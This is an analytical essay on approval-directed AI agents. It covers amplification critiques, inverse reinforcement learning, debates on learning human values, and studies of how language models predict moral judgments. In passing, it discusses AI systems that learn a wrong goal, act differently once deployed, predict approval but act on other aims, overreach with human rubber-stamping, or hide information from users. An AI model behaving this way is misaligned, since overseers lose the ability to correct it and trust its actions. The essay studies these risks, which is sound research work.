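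John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, calls the scheme an infinite bureaucracy. In a post he describes as deliberately uncharitable, he cites an experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which participants took turns of about five minutes at a programming puzzle and left their notes in a shared document. Wentworth relays a participant's account that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in five minutes. He thinks everyone should have expected such problems from experience with ordinary business. He argues that a business owner who knows what they want and a lawyer who knows contracts will usually draw up a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law.

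The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had predicted a similar result before anyone tried the relay, and didn't count it heavily against amplification. He would have been more hopeful with turns of 30 minutes. He also said that copies of one AI differ from a group of strangers, because the designers can work out an elaborate way to cooperate and then use it everywhere. After 100 rounds in which each agent can ask two further questions, the system would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He added that a persuasive but false message could travel up through such an organisation even if every member were honest.

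Ought's relay is therefore good evidence against very short turns among people who haven't practised together, but weaker evidence about trained copies. Wentworth's more general point doesn't depend on the relay. A safety plan built on amplification has to split nearly every difficult problem it meets, and it could fail if even one can't be split. By Wentworth's account, Christiano told him in 2019 that the fallback would be more foundational research, and by 2022 Christiano had largely moved on to that.

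Byrnes rejects iterated amplification too, partly because of his argument about fixed imitators. If no copy of Hugh can do the years of learning that a new field requires, adding more copies won't help. He doesn't claim that the argument rules out approval-directed agents, which he would like to build by other means.

### A plan in concepts that nobody has

Even without amplification, an approval-directed agent has to judge its plans by a model of a person, and that person may not understand them. Byrnes describes this problem in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* and credits it to Abram Demski, an alignment researcher. An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to sound incomprehensible. The real supervisor couldn't evaluate the idea, so a faithful model of the supervisor couldn't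 either.

A human who rates only finished results doesn't face this difficulty to the same degree. An engineer from 1850 could tell at once that a finished radio worked, even if he couldn't say whether adding traces of phosphorus to silicon was a good step towards building one. An approval-directed agent uses the human's judgment during its own planning, so that judgment has to cover steps like adding the phosphorus.

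Demski's original statement was slightly different. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) is mainly about giving an AI goals that concern the outside world, such as building a real bridge instead of playing a video of one to its own camera. While recapping ways to stop AIs from manipulating the source of their ratings, Demski asks how agents that seek approval for each action can compete with systems that plan ahead. (The MONA experiments later tested what an AI loses by giving up such planning.) Byrnes added the emphasis on concepts that no human has. But in the discussion below his post, Demski raises the closely related problem that an AI trying to learn what a person would want it to do in its situation would have to explain its own possible thoughts in terms that person could understand.

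One commenter on Byrnes's post thought that such explanations could solve part of the problem. The AI didn't start with the strange concept, so it must have built it from others, some of which may be closer to what people know. The designers could reward the AI for explanations that the simulated human understands well enough to repeat the experiments. If no explanation succeeds, the concept may be nonsense, and the simulated human would be right to reject the plan.

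This is the condition from the diamond example, applied to ideas as well as evidence. It seems achievable when an explanation takes an afternoon. When understanding the idea would take a human several years of study, the approval model has to predict what Hugh would think after those years, which Byrnes believes a fixed imitator can't do. Hugh could instead approve of the plan because he trusts Arthur's expertise, as a hospital director trusts a surgeon. Arthur could then use everything he knows, but Hugh would no longer be checking the plan itself. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution.

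### When good predictions make the human redundant

If an AI can predict its overseer perfectly, perhaps it is the overseer who adds nothing. This idea came up in comments on a December 2024 post in which Bridgers, Jain and colleagues proposed combining human and AI judgment to oversee AI systems. They argued that even with very capable AI, people would ultimately have to stay involved to decide whether the principles that guide it are reasonable.

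A commenter on the post *Human-AI Complementarity* replied that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system that a good enough AI can predict. Before an important decision, the AI could predict what the committee would say and treat the prediction as its feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet. This is Arthur's rule with a committee in place of Hugh. But the commenter sees the humans' absence as an advantage, partly because nobody can manipulate the committee if it never meets.

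Bridgers answered for the authors by asking how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. People would have to supply some input to find out. If the AI did well, they could supply less, but they would still have to watch for changes in human values and drift in the system. She added that a capable AI might behave differently once it was in use. Her argument concerns training, evaluation and monitoring more than approving each decision as it happens, so it is compatible with Arthur usually acting alone.

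How long it takes people to check an AI's predictions of their judgments depends on how long each judgment takes. Suppose an AI mispredicts Hugh's verdict once in 1,000 cases. Hugh would have to check about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. This would take him 50 hours at a minute per case, but nearly 58 years if he had to reflect on each case for a week.

There is some evidence that human judgment can still add to an AI's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking of AI outputs in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper with the same title as the post. They combined human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was, and the combination did better than either alone. For example, if a hypothetical AI is confident in 80% of cases, and is right in 95% of those and 60% of the rest, it is right in 88% of cases overall. People who are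 right 80% of the time do worse than the AI on average, but if they take over the cases where it is unsure, overall accuracy rises to 92%.

That gain depends on people doing better than the AI in the cases they receive. Bridgers's reason for keeping people involved applies even if they aren't better judges, because the AI is trying to predict their verdicts and they can report those directly. But they must be able to reach a verdict. If Hugh can't understand a plan even with help, he can't say whether the AI has correctly predicted what he would think of it.

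## Can the AI learn the human's goals as a means of earning approval?

An AI that can't simulate Hugh can still work out what he wants and use this to predict his ratings. Christiano makes this point in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, replying to researchers who thought that learning goals was easier and more powerful than learning directly which actions to take. He argues that inferring goals complements seeking approval, because an agent that seeks approval can use anything it learns about its overseer's goals.

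The method he discusses is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what an agent wants by looking for a reward that would explain its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the AI looks for behaviour that earns it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list the usual reasons for preferring IRL to imitation: the AI may have to do better than people or work in new surroundings, and a reward is usually a much shorter description of a task than a list of what to do in every situation.

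Most IRL methods assume that people choose rationally, or rationally with random slips. In a common version, the probability that someone picks option *a* grows with its value to them, *v*(*a*):

P(*a*) is proportional to e^*v*(*a*)

Suppose Hugh drives to work by the motorway nine times out of ten and by the coast road the rest of the time. From those 9 to 1 odds, the method estimates that the motorway is worth about 2.2 units more to him (the natural logarithm of 9). But perhaps the coast road is faster, and Hugh would always take it if he knew. The method would still infer that he prefers the motorway, and another year of observations would only strengthen that inference.

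### Serving an alien overseer

Christiano asks the reader to imagine being the approval-directed agent, with an alien as overseer. One simple strategy is to watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to guess what they value, and help them get it. If the aliens supply a good IRL algorithm as a hint, the agent doesn't have to invent one. The agent might start with another strategy and might eventually find a better one, but in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as this strategy would.

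An approval-directed agent can learn the human's goals as a means of earning approval, which answers the complaint that goals are easier to learn than approval because they are shorter to describe. Any shortcut that helps an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) agent is also available to the approval-directed agent. But this shows only that the approval-directed agent can do at least as well as the IRL agent. If IRL works badly on aliens, the approval-directed agent may also work badly.

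The researchers also objected that ratings of an AI's individual decisions are expensive, while records of what people do, and of which actions lead to which results, are plentiful. Christiano replies that the agent needs only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, for example that the overseer acts to bring about results it wants, and that it approves of an action when it expects such results. The agent can then work out which outcomes the overseer wants, mostly by watching people in many different situations. Giving approval is an action, so the hypothesis about approval is a special case of the one about actions. Christiano points out that a human could guess both without seeing any ratings, and he expects that a good predictor could too.

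A theory of what the aliens approve of could greatly reduce the number of ratings the agent needs. Suppose the aliens' situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether a child is present. That makes about a million kinds of situation, and an agent with no theory of the aliens would need at least one rating for each. But if watching the aliens has left the agent with 1,000 candidate theories of what they approve of, ten ratings could be enough to find the right one, because a well-chosen yes-or-no question can eliminate about half of the remaining theories.

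This works only if the right theory is among the 1,000. A nearly right theory is also hard to rule out. If it fails in one situation in 1,000, ten ratings of randomly chosen situations have only about a 1% chance of including a failure.

### Does this concede the objection?

The commenter on the 2014 essay argued that people approve of actions because of the goals those actions serve. Christiano's hypothesis about what the aliens approve of is almost the same claim, so he grants that a useful approval-directed agent will usually model its overseer's goals. This model could supply much of the information that a blind proposer lacks.

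But Arthur isn't committed to the goals he infers. Suppose the aliens carry blue stones up a hill every evening. An agent that infers that they want blue stones on the hill, and adopts this as its own goal, will build a conveyor belt. An approval-directed agent may start building one too. But if it predicts that the aliens would object, perhaps because each of them has to carry a stone personally, it will stop, even if it has no better theory of what the stones are for. Christiano writes on Arbital that such an agent recognises the learned utility function as an approximation and can deviate from it when it predicts that users would object to the consequences.

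The AI can also revise its method. Whoever designs an IRL algorithm has some standard for judging designs. Approval-direction makes that standard explicit by counting an algorithm as good if it helps the AI find actions that the overseer rates highly. The AI can then improve the algorithm or replace it with a technique that doesn't involve inferring goals. Christiano cares about this because he thinks IRL needs a lot more work before it suits very intelligent agents. He isn't optimistic about finding the "right" answer soon, or sure that there is one.

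An IRL agent can also keep learning, but only within its assumptions about how people choose, so another year of watching Hugh's commute doesn't help. Arthur could correct the mistake by asking Hugh whether he would approve of the coast road today.

This safeguard is in some tension with the claim that a few ratings are enough. Arthur can override an inferred goal only if his approval model differs from it. If he has seen very few ratings, his approval model will consist mostly of the inferred goal, so he will predict approval for the conveyor belt too. To predict the objection, he needs ratings of similar cases or some broader knowledge of what the aliens resent.

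### How values enter through the ratings

In Christiano's bridge example, Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. Whether Arthur accepts the 1% risk of a collapse depends on how heavily Hugh penalises each mistake in his ratings.

To see exactly where Arthur changes his mind, let *p* be the probability of collapse. Hugh gives 1 for the right choice, deducts *d* for driving onto a bridge that falls, and deducts *c* for waiting at a sound one. The expected ratings are:

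Drive: 1 − *p* × *d*

Wait: 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Arthur waits if *d*/*c* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 when *p* is 1%. In other words, he waits if Hugh treats a collapse as more than 99 times as bad as a needless delay. These illustrative figures give the result for three versions of Hugh:

| How bad a collapse is, compared with a needless wait | Deduction for a collapse | Deduction for a needless wait | Expected rating for driving | Expected rating for waiting | What Arthur does |
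|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Drives |
| 50 times as bad | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.980 | Drives |
| 200 times as bad | 1 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Waits |

All three agree that driving is right if the bridge is sound and wrong if it isn't. They differ only in how much they mind each mistake, and this decides what Arthur does. So the commenter was right that approval depends on goals. But nobody had to write a value for human life into Arthur's program, because Hugh supplied it when he chose his ratings.

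The scale from 0 to 1 is awkward when the stakes are very high. Suppose a collapse is as bad as a million needless waits, and the chance of a collapse is 1 in 100,000. Arthur should wait, but the expected ratings are 0.99999 for driving and 0.999999 for waiting. An approval model that is accurate only to the nearest thousandth is too imprecise to distinguish them.

Christiano's other remedy avoids this difficulty by having Hugh give 1 to whichever action was best given what Arthur knew. Hugh then gives waiting 1 and driving 0 even if he knows the bridge is sound, and Arthur can easily predict this. Hugh does the weighing himself, but he has to know what Arthur knows. If he wrongly thinks Arthur has read the engineer's report, he will rate driving highly. In the essay on Arbital, Christiano says that Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur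 is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering.

Arthur could also phone Hugh. If Hugh deducts only 0.001 for the interruption, phoning has an expected rating of 0.999, higher than driving or waiting in any row of the table. Christiano suggests that Hugh can avoid deep misunderstandings by approving of Arthur's decision to consult him. In high-stakes settings, Christiano would sometimes have Hugh insist on being consulted even when Arthur knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows it.

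An agent that only watched Hugh would learn much less from the bridge. It would see him drive across without slowing down. If it assumed he shared its estimate of a 1% risk, it would infer that he considers a collapse less than 99 times as bad as a delay. In fact, he knew the bridge was sound. The agent can't learn his values from his driving unless it knows what he believed.

### The argument between Kosoy and Christiano

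Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued with Christiano at length about whether anyone could separate people's values from their beliefs and mistakes. She planned to define mathematically what it means for a physical agent to have certain values, and then calculate a person's values from observations of that person or from a description of how their mind works.

To make her case, Kosoy also imagined people finding an intelligent alien species, the Zerg, with values and biases unlike their own and happy to be studied. She expected thousands of brilliant people working for many generations to come to understand what the Zerg want. They could then do the same for other species. At that point the work would resemble discovering the laws of physics, a process she thinks people can describe mathematically and automate.

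Christiano doubted that there was a single set of values to find. A person may consist of several processes with different goals. The person's preferences may change over time or depend on the options available, and the result of reflecting on a conflict may depend on where they start. He didn't think his own behaviour was well represented by a score for each state of the world. Kosoy replied that a utility function was meant to capture how people should choose and didn't have to describe how they do. Someone who notices a bias in their own behaviour usually says "it was stupid of me to do X" rather than "I don't know what I want".

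Christiano then asked what result her method would give for a committee. Kosoy answered that a committee that reaches efficient compromises acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose a town can afford a library or a car park. Ann values the library at 3 and the car park at 0, while Bob values them at 0 and 2. If they agree on the library, Ann's share of the weight must be at least 0.4. Further decisions would narrow the range until an observer knew the weights quite well.

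But suppose Ann and Bob quarrel until the money is gone, and the town gets neither. No positive weights on their preferences make this the best outcome. An observer has to either conclude that they wanted nothing, or call the result a mistake and guess what they would otherwise have agreed on. Christiano objected that Kosoy was assuming the committee had already settled its differences, which almost no real committee has. He saw no way to recover the missing compromise except to predict the members' deliberation through to its end.

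Kosoy thought the right mathematics would do this automatically. She described a patient who is 90% sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine, but knows that a controlled trial favoured the conventional pill. If the patient has no time to think, they ignore the trial and take the homeopathic pill. Given time, they realise that trials show which treatments work, and take the conventional one. Kosoy's method would treat the patient as preferring the pill that works, even if they are usually in a hurry and take the homeopathic one.

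They also disagreed about how to train such a system. Kosoy wanted to train it on simulated agents whose values the designers already knew. Christiano replied that the simulated agents would have to look human to the AI. An AI can see that people solve Sudoku puzzles, even if it can't solve them in a human way, so the simulated agents would need that skill and most others. Building them would already mean building powerful AI, so the designers would need to solve alignment first. Kosoy thought the agents had to be only as complex as the AI's own picture of a human.

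Christiano did not reject IRL entirely. He agreed that some utility functions would have good results if an AI maximized them, and that observing people was the way to find such a function. He objected to calculating the function directly from behaviour, but allowed that methods of this kind "may be a useful ingredient".

The most useful comment for approval-direction came from another participant, Jessica Taylor. She pointed out that if a procedure for extracting someone's values goes wrong, the designers get no feedback that would show it, so they would have to solve cognitive science at the first attempt. But anyone can check short-term predictions of what people will do against what happens. Much of the argument between Kosoy and Christiano is therefore about a problem that Arthur doesn't have to solve. He can predict how Ann and Bob will vote tomorrow, and find out whether he was right,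 without knowing what they want as a committee.

Kosoy thought relying on short-term preferences at all was very dangerous, because people are so unreliable. She compared it to giving an ape access to the control panel for nuclear missiles. Her worry is about how good Hugh's approval is, so it would remain even if Arthur predicted that approval perfectly.

### Four explanations of one driver

Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a version of the difficulty. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and *p* now stands for a "planner", meaning everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the person does in each situation, and must infer *R* from it.

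Suppose Hugh always drives across sound bridges and waits at unsafe ones. At least four pairs explain this equally well:

| What Hugh wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the other side alive | Sensibly |
| To fall into the river | He always picks the worst way to get what he wants |
| Nothing | From habit, whatever the consequences |
| To do exactly what he does in each situation, for its own sake | He takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

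Watching Hugh at more bridges won't show which pair is right, because all four predict the same behaviour everywhere. Scientists would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this option, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for the sensible explanation can also calculate what Hugh does, and with a few extra lines it can output "he does this from habit". The habit explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. A few lines can also reverse both Hugh's wants and his way of choosing, which produces the man who wants to drown and always fails.

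They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit one, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for goods was influenced by irrelevant digits from their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the paper presents its conclusion as a conjecture.

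An agent that takes *R* from the wrong row and pursues it more competently than Hugh does could drive him into the river. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. No observation can supply these beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

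The result is much less of a problem for Arthur. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can perfectly predict what Hugh does in every situation. That includes how he rates actions, which is all Arthur needs to know. It doesn't matter which row of the table Arthur believes. If he thinks that Hugh wants to drown, he must also think that Hugh always chooses badly, and the two errors cancel when he predicts a rating. They stop cancelling only if he keeps the goal but discards the account of how Hugh chooses, as an IRL agent does when it tries to outperform the person it learned from.

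The simple strategy from the alien example does the same thing, so it could go wrong in the same way. But Arthur would soon find out, because Hugh would rate help with drowning very low.

No real system can predict Hugh perfectly. Explanations that fit everything Arthur has seen may predict different ratings in a new situation, and he may need a rating from Hugh to choose between them. Hugh's ratings also contain his biases. If an irrelevant number influences his ratings, an accurate model of his approval will reproduce that influence. Asking what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought may remove some of these biases, but somebody has to decide how long he thinks and under what conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. Choosing the conditions is therefore a normative assumption, although a much smaller one than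 a complete theory of human irrationality.

### Does "modelling humans" hide the problem?

IssaRice quotes a critic of the claim that an AI will predict what people want by modelling them. The critic suspected that this meant "sweeping the same unsolved issues under the rug" by moving them into the model of the human.

A comment on Arbital by a supporter of the act-based approach describes a very similar disagreement. A user tells an AI to paint all the cars pink, and the AI treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would care about how well a step helps to turn cars pink, but also about other things, such as large side effects. The commenter wanted the AI to learn this from the plans that people reject, while the commenter's opponent didn't expect such lessons to be easy to learn. Both agreed that the AI had to avoid the side effects,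 but they disagreed about whether ordinary learning could teach it to.

Taylor described how the hidden problem might cause harm. To predict how someone will answer a hard mathematical question, an AI may have to break the question into parts and solve them itself. To predict a plan someone would make after two weeks' thought, it may guess their goal and then do its own planning. If it is excellent at planning but only mediocre at guessing goals, it could predict well throughout training and later produce a very competent plan for the wrong goal. She thought a very accurate predictor would be safe and a partly accurate one might not be, though the argument didn't fully convince her. Another participant thought an AI wouldn't need built-in planning to predict planners, just as it doesn't need built-in weather to predict the weather.

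The danger depends on how much thinking the AI has to predict. Taylor accepted that an AI might predict a minute of someone's thought by recognising patterns, with little planning. A system that predicts Hugh's quick ratings is therefore less dangerous than one that predicts his conclusions after weeks of study. The first system also outputs a number rather than a plan, although a wrong number can still do harm if the AI searches for the action with the highest rating.

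Christiano answers that predicting approval is the kind of problem AI researchers are already trying to solve. He thinks an AI that can't do it would probably also be much worse than a human at acting in the world. This is a good reason to expect the AI to predict Hugh's ordinary judgments accurately, and Hugh can check those predictions by making the judgments himself. It is a weaker reason to expect accurate predictions of judgments he has never had time to make, so the critic's complaint still has force there.

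## How much must the AI know about human values?

The harm that mispredicting Hugh's judgment can do depends on which judgments the AI gets wrong. If safety only requires it to predict the obvious ones, a rough approval model may be enough. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong argued that a powerful AI needs far more than that, because without human values it can't tell which of its effects are large or dangerous.

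He was responding to a two-stage plan in which researchers first learn to make a powerful AI do even one task safely, and then point it at human values. The usual test for the first stage, proposed by Yudkowsky, is to put on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. No human can do this, so an AI that succeeds is very powerful. If it also doesn't cheat on the meaning of "strawberry" or rebuild the world in the process, supporters of the plan would call it aligned and safe. Its makers could then add human values, perhaps by having it work out what moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

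Armstrong doesn't think an AI could pass this test unless it already had the values. Whatever it does will affect the world. It may order supplies, people will react to the news that it exists, and even tiny disturbances eventually change the weather. Its designers want to rule out large and dangerous effects, but what counts as large or dangerous depends on what people care about.

Suppose the AI notices that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The shift is an enormous effect when measured by the mass displaced, and killing everyone is a trivial one, because all living people together weigh about half a billion tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An AI that tried to minimise displaced mass might kill everyone so that it could correct the orbits without interference.

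Similar problems arise after the AI has put the strawberries on the plate. If it made them with a swarm of nanobots, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use the nanobots afterwards. Armstrong concludes that every decision involves a trade-off between effects, and that the AI needs a good understanding of human values to make that trade-off, even in situations unlike any it has learned from.

He listed chaotic changes in the weather among the large effects that people don't mind. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people leave hurricanes to chance only because they can't steer them. An AI that could foresee how running a fan would alter a hurricane's path would have to weigh that effect, which no human running a fan has ever considered. If this is right, the AI needs to know more about human values as its foresight improves.

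Even without a definition of "large", Hugh's ratings would rule out killing everyone for the sake of the orbits. But the approval model still has to account for every side effect that Arthur can foresee and Hugh would mind.

### Some values, and a question when unsure

Rohin Shah agreed that any safe AI will contain some information about human values, but called this a very weak conclusion. GPT-3, a 2020 language model (a program trained to predict text), already contained a great deal of such information, possibly more than Shah himself had. He saw no reason to conclude that designers must build in all of human values. An AI could do what a well-motivated human assistant would do in its place, which requires some knowledge of the employer's values but not answers to exotic philosophical questions.

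Another participant described two jobs that Alice might give an assistant. In one, she wants as much help as possible, but the assistant must be very sure to avoid anything she would consider catastrophic, and can always do nothing when in doubt. A conscientious stranger could manage this by watching her and asking a lot of questions. In the other, the assistant must turn Alice's preferences into a utility function and maximize it in every possible situation, however bizarre. This is far harder, and a single misunderstanding could be disastrous.

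Armstrong thought that even the first job would require most of the knowledge needed for the second. To make Alice a cup of tea, the AI has to know which trade-offs are acceptable, and by then it "may as well be fully aligned anyway". The other participant replied that learning people's norms is a different task from making an AI follow them. An AI could learn what people widely accept from many YouTube videos. Complicated norms would take more videos to learn, but making the AI want to stay within them would be no harder for the designers. Arthur's design similarly separates a huge approval model from a one-line rule.

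Armstrong then asked what the AI should do if its actions will determine which of two designs for a general AI people adopt, and both would take the world into unknown territory. Shah answered that it should act like a good personal assistant. It should tell the human about both possibilities, give true and useful information about the consequences, and ask. If the AI can predict that the answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how the human would like to be consulted. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can choose at random or take an average. If there is no time to ask, it should go with its best guess.

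Shah expected that most failures caused by incomplete knowledge of human values would be unlikely to arise, could be avoided by asking, or wouldn't matter very much. He gave two examples of the failures he meant:

- An AI thinks it is acceptable to inject its user with heroin, because it predicts that the user will then want more heroin.
- An AI doesn't know whether its user would rather explore space or stay on Earth. It guesses that the user wants to stay, and takes irreversible steps that prevent them from ever leaving.

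Asking the user beforehand would prevent both. The heroin case also shows why the timing matters, since the user would answer differently after the injection.

### Wei Dai's hard cases

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, offered Shah five cases in which asking might not be enough. One was about AIs that merge by combining their utility functions, and another was about people who fear punishment from whoever may be simulating them. The other three are easier to connect with Hugh.

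In the first of these, a friend sends Hugh a new moral argument that bears on a decision he is about to make. A hostile AI may have manipulated the friend, so Hugh's AI doesn't know if it is safe to show him the message. Shah would have the AI explain its worry and let Hugh decide. Dai replied that incautious people would read such messages and be deceived, while cautious people would stop discussing philosophy with anyone. Shah suggested that the AI could mention that equally persuasive arguments existed on the other side. Dai pointed out that people can fall for bad counterarguments too, so it might not be safe to read those either.

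The second case is a user who asks an AI to make them more faithful to a religion or a cause. Shah didn't think it would be terrible if a few people locked in bad values, and he didn't expect many to try. Dai expected some people to gain status in their group by doing it, and others to copy them to avoid falling behind. Here the AI does exactly what the user approves of, so predicting the user's approval more accurately wouldn't help.

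In the third case, someone threatens to create a vast amount of simulated suffering unless Hugh hands over most of his resources. Shah first said that this wasn't a failure of knowledge, since Hugh knows he doesn't want the suffering. Dai answered that Hugh's uncertainty about his own values makes him easier to threaten. If he knew that happy lives could outweigh suffering, he could keep his resources and create more than enough happiness to make up for it. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values would help here where an AI merely trying to do what its user wants would not. Asking Hugh doesn't help, because he doesn't know whether happy lives can outweigh suffering.

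They also disagreed about how much these cases matter. Shah guessed, with what he called "very fake numbers", that AI systems with the wrong intentions were 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to threaten humanity's survival. Dai put the ratio between one and five. The cases show that an AI could defer to people perfectly and still leave them with serious problems, but they don't refute Shah's claim about the heroin and the journey to space.

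### Gross harms and subtle ones

Christiano also thinks some knowledge is enough, and claims that even the vaguest understanding of people rules out killing the user. He pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one in the middle of a huge crater. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and this will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

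By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky objected that an AI might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get the utility function slightly wrong, and kill its users because killing them scored highest. Christiano replied that any human would find this a comically bad prediction of what people would approve of. He admitted that this left open how much of the obviousness comes from humans being the ones predicting humans.

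The crater example works well for gross harms, because nearly every theory of Hugh predicts that he would object to being killed. Theories are more likely to disagree about subtle harms. Suppose Arthur has 100 equally plausible theories of Hugh and must decide whether to delete an upsetting message to Hugh from his sister. If 80 of them predict that Hugh would be glad to be spared the message and 20 that he would be furious, deleting it looks like the choice he would probably approve of. Arthur can't easily ask him, because the question would reveal that there was a message. If Arthur deletes it and that was a mistake, Hugh may never find out, so he couldn't correct it.

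Other harms come from a series of steps that each look fine. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motivations that matter most for safety are those that make an AI reject options for "rogue" behaviour, and that these needn't be especially human-like. It focuses on dangerous actions, which an AI can refuse one at a time. But according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, suppose Hugh tells his AI assistant, Arthur, never to publish his customer list. On Monday Arthur asks to copy the list to a shared folder, and on Thursday Arthur asks to make the folder public. Hugh could approve both requests without noticing that together they publish the list. To predict Hugh's considered verdict on Thursday's request, Arthur has to connect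 it with Monday's.

An AI that asks when unsure also depends on how carefully people answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an AI agent. Participants either decided on every action, let a model handle some actions and decided the rest, or set standing rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 113 people supervised a simulated day of actions, and that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. When the agent asked, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. They may have been less careful in a simulation than they would be with their own accounts, but the result is still a problem for Shah's assistant, which relies on the human to catch what it doesn't know.

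### What language models changed

When Armstrong and Shah had their exchange, GPT-3 was the obvious example of an AI that knew something about human values. Its successor GPT-4, released in 2023, could discuss ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic.

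Barnett addressed his argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble understanding people. But he thought MIRI had expected difficulty with what it called value identification, which means producing a function that people can consult to tell valuable outcomes from bad ones. This differs from understanding because an AI might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when asked, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as good as an average person's. People could ask it, for example, whether it was a good idea to throw the mother out of the burning building.

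Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He thought the difficulty was in getting an AI to want the right things, as he also wrote in his later note on the Outcome Pump. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because the designers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences by methods that are already unreliable.

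A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post suggested that the complexity of human values might matter less now, because a program could refer to them with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. Someone else objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context of the decision, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow the AI's whole train of thought.

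Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubted that answers to moral dilemmas contain enough information about human values. He thought that what people value about the distant future depends on how they reflect and resolve their inner conflicts, and that they haven't formed a simple concept of it that an AI could pick out. He therefore expected that a powerful AI that pushed as hard as possible towards GPT-4's idea of "moral" would produce a bad future, even if GPT-4 answered everyday questions well.

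Arthur doesn't have to share Hugh's values, only to predict his ratings and choose by them. Barnett's evidence is directly relevant to whether an AI can make such predictions, and it weakens the objection that an AI can't have a usable model of what people want until it is nearly superhuman. It is less relevant to whether the AI will choose by them, because training might produce a system that predicts approval very well but chooses its actions on some other basis. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two studies in which language models made decisions that differed from their stated moral positions, and describes this as a gap between values and actions.

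VojtaKovarik, another participant in the discussion, accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they care robustly. He wanted to know if they would still care when running for a long time as powerful agents, and he would have been more optimistic if users couldn't talk the models out of their safeguards. A year later, Barnett said he had worded his post carelessly but still held its main point, that language models generally carry out instructions as intended and don't pursue them to a literal extreme.

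### How well do models predict human judgments?

Barnett relied mostly on everyday experience with GPT-4. Researchers have also taken measurements, and the early results were impressive. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion.

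Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that this result depended on familiar wording. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. They then collected new ratings from people and from several models. These are some of the average ratings, with negative numbers for wrong actions and positive numbers for right ones:

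| What the person does | Change in wording | People's rating, before and after | GPT-4o-mini's rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an elder's beard | "to shame him" becomes "to shave him" | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Closes a lift door on someone elderly | A neighbour becomes a mosquito | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |
| Pays off debts first | Before buying "things for themselves" becomes "food for their children" | 2.56, then −0.32 | 3.70, then 3.81 |
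| Handles a wounded combatant to gain information | "Broke the hand" becomes "took the hand" | −2.30, then −1.16 | −3.94, then −2.59 |

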